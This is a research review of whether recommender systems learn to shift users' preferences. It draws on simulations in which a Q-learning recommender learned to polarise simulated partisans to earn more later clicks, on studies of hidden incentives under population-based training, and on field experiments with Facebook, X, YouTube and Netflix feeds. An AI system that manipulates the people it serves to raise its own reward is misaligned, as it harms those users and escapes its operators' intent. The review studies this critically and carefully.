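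The policy learned to show left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed which side they were on. During the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It also did this with types of user that were absent from training, including more extreme partisans and partisans who disliked centrist content.

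In the simulation, showing the strong left-wing user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks on it with a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing article. On average, it raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by 0.022. The feed therefore needs 14 later left-wing articles to make up the loss, so polarising her increases total clicks only in about the first half of the session. If the system knew her views from the start, it would get about 14.8 clicks by showing 11 right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

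The policy used the polarising tactic on every user except the centrist, whose opinions recommendations cannot change in the simulation. It showed him articles roughly in proportion to his initial preferences. This difference is good evidence that the policy learned the tactic because of its polarising effect, and not by an accident of training.

Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. The alternative earned similar rewards and did little polarising, because it would show a partisan only about three opposing articles in its random phase. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the tampering policy. Evans and Kasirzadeh find this more concerning because tampering brought so little extra reward. The similar rewards also suggest that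 a platform in this simulated world could rule out tampering without losing much reward.

### What the simulation assumes

An obvious objection to Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation is that they built in the effect they found. Their simulated users become more partisan after seeing opposing articles because the code makes them. They based this rule on a 2018 field experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they acknowledge that it is a great simplification. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about whether recommendations polarise real people.

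The tactic also benefits from the assumptions that users' new opinions never fade and that nobody closes the app during a run of unwelcome articles. Evans and Kasirzadeh also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version that large platforms would need might have settled on a good policy that left users' opinions unchanged. Strictly, the proof applies only if the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which it doesn't here because users' opinions are hidden.

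The objection doesn't affect the finding about learning. The reward counted only clicks, and the system had no access to users' opinions and no instructions to change them. From clicks alone, it learned to identify a user's side and to accept fewer clicks for several steps in order to get more later. If real recommendations can change people in ways that raise their later engagement, a sufficiently capable system with a long enough planning horizon has both the incentive and the ability to learn how. Simulations cannot show whether recommendations can change real people in this way, or by how much.

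The direction of the effect matters less. If users instead drifted towards whatever they saw, sending them opposing articles would no longer increase clicks, but gradually leading them towards the content that draws the most clicks might. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) draws on a model of opinion in which what people read can either attract or repel them. The thesis studies intentional influence, using rewards designed to make a system polarise or depolarise its simulated users, some of whom leave the platform. Sparr presents it as a warning about future systems, not as proof that such tampering is happening or is even possible with current methods.

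### More realistic users

These simulations date from 2021 to 2023, as does an experiment by Carroll and co-authors on preference shifts. Researchers have since built more realistic simulated users, but generally to answer other questions. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses a language model to play each user. The model receives a description of the user's stubbornness and stance on an 11-level scale, then writes posts, reads other users' posts, and reports the user's new stance. However, the recommendation algorithms follow set rules, so the study can show how recommendations affect these users but not whether a system would learn to exploit the effect.

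*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) also uses language models to simulate users. Each simulated user has a psychological profile based on a real person's past behaviour, and the profile changes as the user sees and chooses new items. The study examines whether repeated recommendations narrow what these users encounter, not whether a recommender plans to narrow it. Using language models also doesn't remove the problem of built-in effects, because how readily a simulated user changes its mind depends on the model and its instructions. Researchers would still need to check this against real people.

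Engineers have meanwhile built simulated users to train recommenders. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used Q-learning to train a recommender on a model that Pinterest had trained to predict reactions to recommendations. The simulated user's general interests stay fixed throughout a session, although its recent responses affect what it does next. The recommender could therefore learn that one kind of video leads people to watch another, but it could not learn to change anyone's lasting interests.

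*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* describes a music recommender that plans more literally. A model trained on listening records predicts how a person would respond to a series of songs. The recommender simulates several possible futures and picks the song with the highest predicted long-term reward. More computing time for these simulations raised the predicted rewards without further training. The experiments used recorded data, so they measured predicted rewards rather than listeners' actual responses to the recommendations.

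A direct follow-up to Evans and Kasirzadeh's test would train a planning recommender on users whose opinions can change, and base those changes on measurements of real people. None of these four studies does both.

### How far ahead platforms look

Most large recommenders still seem to focus on the immediate response. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes it as common practice to predict how likely someone is to briefly engage with each item and show the item with the highest likelihood. Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" in recommenders at web scale. In July 2026, another team at Pinterest still called it difficult to deploy (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). It needs a great deal of interaction data, there may be hundreds of millions of items to choose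 from, and a reward that suits a home page may not suit search.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always involve a long horizon, so reports that a platform uses it can also mislead. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends videos on the two main feeds of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The feeds have 400 million daily users. Engineers used reinforcement learning to align the system with user preferences, and time in the app rose by 0.54% on one feed and 1.24% on the other when a reward model helped select the videos. But according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, the training makes OneRec agree with an existing ranking model and doesn't optimise long-term reward. Training of this kind adds no incentive to change users for later gain beyond any that the ranking model already has.

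Other systems plan further ahead. In live tests on a video platform, RecoMind increased the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, but it planned only to the end of each user's session. *xMTF* (2025) describes another live video platform, where reinforcement learning combines predictions of likes, comments, viewing time and other responses into one ranking score. Its engineers judge the result by daily watch time, which they treat as a sign of overall satisfaction. The model learns from each session as soon as the user leaves, and the updated version then goes live.

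The system with the longest horizon is one that Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested on live Kuaishou users in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*. It is designed to maximise the value of each relationship between a viewer and a video maker over its whole life, with rewards for clicking, watching, following and sending gifts, which bring in revenue. Li and colleagues describe the aim as strengthening "mutual stickiness". Looking this far ahead is hard because a viewer and a video maker may meet again only after a long gap. The engineers could use the stored logs to link one meeting to the next only 47% of the time, so they trained another model to fill in what was missing.

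This system resembles the narrow feed because it gives immediate credit for helping to turn an occasional viewer into a follower or a paying fan. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a project by researchers at Kuaishou and Nanyang Technological University, rewards such changes even more directly. A human or a program compares two records of user behaviour and marks the better one. For example, a user who visits more often and consumes more each time is rated above one who becomes less active. A model learns a reward from these comparisons, and that reward is used to train the recommender. Xue and colleagues interpret growing use as growing satisfaction, but someone developing a habit she regretted would produce the same record.

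The discount factor determines whether a recommender benefits from influencing users when the extra clicks come later. The music recommender described above uses 0.9, for example. At that rate, showing one right-wing article to the strong left-wing user in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation would lose 0.3 clicks, and the later gains would be worth at most 0.2. Polarising her would therefore not be worthwhile, however long the session lasted. The narrow feed at the start of this section would still be the better strategy at 0.9, because tastes in that example change much faster. Engineers therefore can't tell whether a horizon is short enough to be safe without knowing how quickly their users change.

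A company can also give a recommender a long-term incentive without reinforcement learning. For each recommendation in its logs, Pinterest adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that followed in the same session, giving later ones less weight. An ordinary prediction model learns to forecast this total, and Pinterest uses the forecast in its ranking. Wang and colleagues report that this "downstream reward" raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. Pinterest has since introduced such rewards in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

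This method avoids much of the engineering, but it can still favour items that change users. Suppose the feed from the start of this section had chosen between broad and narrow items at random. In its logs, sessions that started with a narrow item would average about a quarter of a click more than those that started with a broad one, because the first narrow item made later ones more attractive. A model trained on these totals would learn to start with a narrow item. The effect would not appear in the logs if the feed had only shown broad items, so both this method and reinforcement learning from logs depend on what earlier policies tried.

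Planning for the long term needn't lead to narrower recommendations. When Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicted a lasting increase in visits, deep engagement with varied content was among the strongest signs. Skimming many topics was a poor sign once they controlled for how much each person had seen. These are correlations, so they don't show that varied content brings people back. Pinterest nevertheless added a reward for getting users to engage with items unlike their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who used the site for two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The test measured what people did while the new ranking was choosing what they saw, so it doesn't show whether their interests widened.

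## How preferences can drift when nothing plans ahead

Evans and Kasirzadeh suggested that engineers could prevent user tampering by building recommenders that don't plan for the long term. That would remove one incentive to change users, but users might change anyway. A recommender that considers only the next click still determines what people see, and their tastes may adapt to it. A company may also keep whichever version earned the most engagement over several weeks, which rewards long-term influence even if no version plans for it. A recommender can also learn from behaviour prompted by something else, such as a publicity campaign.

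### Feedback between tastes and recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user's tastes as a list of numbers, p, with one number for each attribute, such as music or comedy. Each item has a similar list, q. Both lists have length 1, meaning that the squares of their numbers add up to 1. To find how much the user likes an item, multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives p · q. A negative total means that she dislikes it. After she consumes the item, her tastes become

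new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable she is. Items she likes pull her tastes towards them, and items she dislikes push her tastes away.

Take a user who scores 0.8 for music and 0.6 for comedy, on a platform that has only pure music videos (1, 0) and pure comedy videos (0, 1). A myopic system shows her music because her music score is higher. If η is 0.5, the video adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that score, raising it to 1.2, while her comedy score stays at 0.6. Dividing both by the length of the new list, about 1.34, gives 0.89 and 0.45. She now likes music more and comedy less, so the system shows her music again. After five videos, her scores are about 0.995 and 0.10.

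Dean and Morgenstern prove that, in their model, a system that keeps showing a user the best available match will shift her tastes unless the match is exact. Across a population, people who started with varied tastes converge on whichever item was nearest to their own, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". High ratings don't rule out this drift, because in the model a user comes to love almost anything she mildly liked at first. Real users may not behave this way, because they also get bored, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge would work in the opposite direction.

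*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) compares myopic and far-sighted systems in a related simulation. For many of the simulated items, the user's interest grew when she clicked on a recommendation and shrank when she ignored it. The myopic system knew her interests exactly and always showed her the five items she currently liked most. The far-sighted system chose the five whose appeal would grow fastest. Over 5,000 steps, the far-sighted system drove her interests to extremes fastest. The myopic system came second, ahead of two standard algorithms that had to learn her interests from clicks, so accurate prediction sped up the drift. Her interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the underlying cause was the simulated user's psychology.

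Feedback can broaden what each person consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data to simulate shoppers and periodically retrained the recommender on their purchases. Each shopper bought a wider range of products over time, but demand as a whole became concentrated on a few popular ones. Under some recommenders, shoppers also became more alike.

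Retraining can make drift hard to notice. Suppose a model uses its estimate of a user's interest in folk music to decide how many folk songs to show her. Her click rate on folk songs is 0.2 + 0.6 × the estimate, so it would be 0.2 if the model showed her none. A first estimate of 0.3 leads to a click rate of 0.38. Engineers retrain the model, its estimate becomes 0.38, and her click rate rises to 0.43. With repeated retraining, the estimate and the click rate both settle at 0.5. The model is then perfectly accurate, but its recommendations have raised her click rate to more than double what it would be if she were shown no folk songs.

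*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, calls this a stable point and compares it to an echo chamber, because the data that the model helps to produce never contradict it. The survey also divides a deployed model's error into two parts. The first is the model's error on data collected under the previous model, and reducing it is called "learning". The second is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on people, and reducing it is called "steering". Ordinary retraining is meant to reduce only the first part, so any steering is a side effect. A company that compares models after deploying them measures both parts together, and may keep a model because steering lowered its error.

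### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection of this kind changes how myopic systems behave. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's outputs cause in its own future inputs. For example, a recommender can change its users' interests or which people use the service. A news feed could become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Some shifts are welcome, such as when a good collision alarm reduces the number of collisions in its own data.

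Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. In the news feed, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others, but training on one click at a time can hide it.

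The main form of selection Krueger and colleagues tested was population-based training, which tunes learning systems automatically. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it scores them, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as learning speed. They applied it to two "unit tests", tasks simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

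In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner's prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A learner that exploits this accepts at least 0.25 of extra squared error now to make a later prediction easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

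| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner with a discount factor of zero should ignore that later loss and defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it gives up reward now to change a later state, as the planning feed did when it showed partisans articles they disliked.

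Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, learners often failed, particularly when populations were large and selection was frequent. The performance measure hadn't changed, and each learner's own training was still myopic.

They suggest two explanations: selection can depend on performance over a longer period than the learners' own training does, and it can favour learners whose earlier actions left them in a good position. A steady cooperator earns 0 at each step. If it switches to defecting, it earns ½ once, thanks to its earlier cooperation, and −½ from then on, so selection tends to remove it. This would explain why learners sometimes failed even when selection took place after every step.

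Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed in 10 of 30 runs, mostly cooperating even without any outside selection. The learner usually repeated its last action, so its experience of cooperating came mainly from steps that followed earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. This happened only when the researchers chose starting conditions that allowed it, but it shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

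### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The user always becomes more interested in the subject of the top article. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict what each type of user will click on. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected the more accurate recommenders every ten steps.

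Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. In a typical run, a single type of user dominated the service after a few hundred steps. Faster learning doesn't fully explain the difference, because selected recommenders with an accuracy above 60% changed their users more than equally accurate unselected ones did. Below 60%, selected recommenders changed their users less than unselected ones did, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders can exploit the incentive.

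The researchers had built the shifts into the simulation, so their finding is that selection increased them. Selection had this effect only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, "context swapping", which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. When a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the sacrifice. In the unit tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the failures in Q-learning.

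In the news service, context swapping made no significant difference to how much selected recommenders changed their users. It mainly slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues believe this is because the copies develop different mixes of users and interests, so what works in one may not work in the next. A real platform would face the same difficulty if it rotated recommenders between groups of users with different tastes.

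### Selection on real platforms

Ordinary product testing can work like population-based training. Suppose engineers test two versions of the feed that chose between broad and narrow items. One version shows broad items, the other happens to show narrow ones, and each user keeps the same version throughout. Because users come to like narrow items more as they see them, the narrow version would lose a test that lasted three recommendations but win one that lasted ten, and after the longer test the engineers would keep it. Neither version plans anything, but the length of the test has the same effect as a planning horizon. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that economic competition could exert similar pressure, even if nobody runs a test.

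YouTube has automated much of its testing. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a ranking model, including to its reward function. One agent trains the candidates and scores them on logged data. Another chooses which to try on live users and records how they affect slower "north star" business metrics. Both agents use these records in their next choices. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand.

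In one case, the system changed the reward to include a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content. This raised a site-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. YouTube's ranking model isn't myopic, because it already estimates long-term value by reinforcement learning, but the outer process would add a long-term incentive even if the model were myopic. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction in some places and long-term engagement in others. Their results don't show whether any of the changes altered what users want.

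Testing more versions of a feed could strengthen the incentive. In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, large populations of learners failed more often because they were more likely to include one that did unusually well by changing its environment. *EvoRec* (2026) describes a system on an advertising platform that keeps improving its recommender "without human intervention". However, *RecHarness* (2026) reports that such systems have low success rates when language models are free to choose what to try, so many of their experiments may achieve little for now.

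### A campaign that changed the feed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the campaign increased late-night viewing, and argues that this happened because the recommender learned from people's responses.

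The platform, which they don't name, ran the experiment from 29 April to 6 May and randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking gave the reminders a small boost for each of these users until one appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

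During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher a week later and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed between 0.8% and 1% higher for six weeks, though in half of those weeks the difference was only marginally significant. Late-night use fell slightly among users who had not been on the app late at night in the previous week, so the reminders may have worked as intended on some people, but this result was also only marginally significant.

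Luo and colleagues suggest that the increase occurred because the recommender had underestimated some users' taste for celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence of its mistake. In their model, a platform changes its recommendations only when its estimate has moved far enough to make the change worthwhile. Suppose a user's taste is 0.6, the platform's estimate is 0.2, and it acts only on changes larger than 0.1. Routine data might move the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, to 0.24, and her feed would stay the same. If the campaign's data moved it halfway, to 0.4, the platform would change her feed, and the change would outlast the campaign.

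The best evidence for this explanation is how the feed changed afterwards. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.5% and celebrity entertainment by 0.6%, while the shares of news, cars and books fell. In general, the more often a category had appeared alongside celebrity videos in fans' feeds before the campaign, the more its share grew. Users also became more likely to watch what they were offered in almost every category. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content, this increase should have followed the same pattern, but it did not. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

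Other evidence is weaker. Celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as the model predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later might have seen a different mix of videos even if the platform's estimate of their tastes had not changed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the reminders made people more willing to use the platform in general.

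Luo and colleagues interpret the result as the discovery of existing tastes, and their model assumes that tastes stay fixed. But the experiment measured viewing, so it can't show whether users already had these tastes or acquired them from the new recommendations. Some users may also have got into the habit of staying up. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would have repeated old viewing patterns rather than changed the mix of videos, but users could have formed a habit and also changed what they watched. The experiment therefore shows a lasting influence on behaviour, but not a preference shift.

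### Responsibility without a goal

The outcome was the opposite of the platform's publicly stated aim, although the platform earns more when people watch more. In the simulated news service, the network predicted clicks and the selection process compared accuracy, and neither contained a goal of changing readers. A system can therefore influence people even if none of its components represents that goal. Whether unintended influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

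The company that runs the system still makes the choices that produce the influence. Krueger and colleagues argue that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps to determine the means. The company chooses both, along with how long tests last, which version is kept and what data go into retraining. *Performative Power* (2022) likewise describes steering as something a company can do when it has enough power over the people its predictions affect. It can then reduce its prediction errors by making people more predictable, as well as by learning about them. The company is also usually best placed to find out whether users have changed, because it can give similar users different versions of a feed and compare them months later.

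## What experiments on real platforms show about changed preferences

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that the best way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they like. The system can then find items they are more likely to click on. Russell said that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He was describing systems already in use.

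zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone could back this up. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users. With existing algorithms, however, any gain from making people more predictable seemed likely to be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already wanted to click on. A commenter offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds: people click on extreme political content, so the system shows them more of it, and if they become more radical, that is a by-product. Others replied with anecdotes about cable news and a paper on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning for notifications. Nobody cited an experiment that had measured a change in users' preferences.

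### What a convincing test would need

Russell's explanation and the commenter's both predict feeds full of extreme politics and users who grow more extreme, so finding these would not show which is right. Researchers would have to assign people to feeds at random, since people who choose a feed may differ from those who don't. They would also have to measure something other than platform use, such as survey opinions, and run the experiment long enough for tastes to form. To support Russell's explanation in particular, they would have to show that changed users earn the system more reward than they would have if they had not changed.

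zdgroff suggested giving one group a recommender and another group none, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. Suppose that two groups use different feeds for six months and then an identical feed for a week. If one group watches for 40 minutes a day that week and the other for 36, the extra four minutes must come from what the six months did to people, apart from chance. The difference could still reflect information and not taste. As zdgroff pointed out, someone who has discovered a new YouTube channel may click on more of its videos without wanting anything different from before.

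### What people watch and read

Changing a feed reliably changes what people consume. In the largest experiment on this, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. The research was done by Netflix employees. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the original recommender while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The updated recommender raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. It also moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 1.2% for plays and 5.7% for recommendations.

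These results contrast with those of the simulation described earlier, in which shoppers' demand became concentrated on a few products. But Netflix compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one, so the experiment can't show what people would watch without recommendations. It is also unclear whether people valued the extra viewing as much as the rest. They finished more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of plays that received a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the additional plays were of titles people cared less about, and they could not establish whether users had switched to better matches.

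On social media, researchers have usually compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta staff worked together to alter the feeds of Americans who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average monthly user, while those moved to the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the ranked group. On Facebook, the chronological group saw 43% fewer uncivil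 posts but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources.

Two further experiments in the same project changed what the Facebook feed contained. One removed reshared posts for three months in a study of about 23,000 people (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This more than halved the share of political news in their feeds and left them knowing less about the news. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 users. For the treatment group, Facebook demoted content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, cutting it from 54% to 36% of what they saw. Most of the replacement came from politically neutral sources, not from those with opposing politics.

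Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a similar comparison without the company's help. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of these users, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. Among those 1,206, switching to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

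YouTube has not opened its feed to a comparable outside test, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched one video, then chose up to four more from lists based on YouTube's real recommendations. Some saw balanced lists, with two videos from each side, while others saw slanted lists, with three videos that agreed with the last one they had watched and one that did not.

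The slanted lists raised the liberal share of choices by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in viewing needn't reflect any change in what people wanted. Slanted lists kept moderates on the site 7.3 minutes longer after a liberal first video in one experiment, but shortened their visits by 4.9 minutes after a conservative first video in another. A system that maximises viewing time therefore wouldn't always gain from slanting its lists.

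### Mood

Feeds also affect how people feel while scrolling. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and used a language model to find political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and in the other it inserted extra ones, which raised exposure by 23%.

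Piccardi and colleagues used short surveys inside the feed to ask participants how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger fell by 5 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by 5 among those who saw more. Sadness followed the same pattern, with changes of about 4 points, while calm and excitement did not change. This fits the earlier Twitter audit, in which ranked tweets left readers angrier than chronological ones. But in a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling each emotion that week, so the effects were probably short-lived.

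Gauthier and colleagues likewise found no effect on life satisfaction from switching X's ranking on or off. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that using Facebook harms well-being, but this harm could come from the platform's ranking, from what friends post, or from the time it takes up.

### Political opinions

The results for opinions are more mixed. In the table, affective polarisation means dislike of the opposing party, usually measured by asking people to rate their warmth towards it from 0 to 100.

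| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content, Facebook | 3 months | None detected; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted instead of balanced lists, YouTube-like site | About 23 minutes | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
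| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, X | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on current issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, X | 7 weeks | None detected |

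Removing reshared posts from Facebook had no detectable effect on polarisation either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same collaboration with Meta, reports the same result from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

Liu and colleagues also tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube draws people in with ever more extreme videos. They gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalation made no difference to people's opinions. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect persuasion. The researchers also found that YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

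The two experiments on X show that feeds can change political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects they found to about three years of the rise in partisan hostility among Americans, but this comparison describes only the size of the shift, which they measured the day after the experiment ended. Their browser extension changed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed largely alone. Experiments that change many things at once may obscure such an effect. When earlier field experiments showed people more content from the other political side, one found less polarisation and another found more. Evans and Kasirzadeh built their simulated political feed on the finding of more polarisation, so its central assumption is far from settled.

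Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. The ranked feed had more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and fewer posts by news organisations (11% against 27%). Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Most of those whose views changed seem to have been Republicans and independents. Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

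### Whether tastes change for good

A lasting change in taste is harder to demonstrate than a change in opinion. The best candidate is a change in the accounts that people on X followed. Among users who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed then followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Afterwards, the chronological feeds of those who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not.

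Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Someone who followed an activist because of the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts in a chronological one. If they are right, the ranking had a lasting effect on what people see, which may be why their opinions persisted. But following an account takes one click, and people rarely unfollow accounts. The experiment therefore can't show whether users acquired a taste for activist posts or just didn't bother to unfollow anyone.

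Differences between the users themselves might instead explain the asymmetry. People had to actively choose X's chronological feed, and those who did were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results hold when the researchers reweight the sample to account for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that people who like to control their own feed might react differently to an algorithm in ways the survey did not capture.

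When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content on Facebook, users became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw. Perhaps they still wanted such content after three months of seeing less of it, or perhaps the posts that remained were the most appealing ones. Netflix's experiment and the Chinese campaign against late-night viewing recorded only what people did while a recommender was choosing for them. Users of the updated Netflix recommender found what they played slightly higher on the page. This could happen because the recommender predicted their choices better or because it made them easier to predict. None of these experiments ended by giving both groups the same recommendations to see whether they would choose differently.

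### Why short null results leave room for slow change

A three-month experiment can't show whether small shifts in opinion accumulate or fade over years of Facebook use. Suppose a ranked feed shifts opinion by 0.03 standard deviations every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could easily have missed this, because their experiment could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. If the shifts accumulated, they would reach 0.6 after five years, which is large for any influence on political opinion. They might also fade as fast as they arrived, as the anger on X seems to have done.

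An average can also hide large changes in a few people. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not change the rest, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a small but highly susceptible group, and they struggled to recruit even the participants they had.

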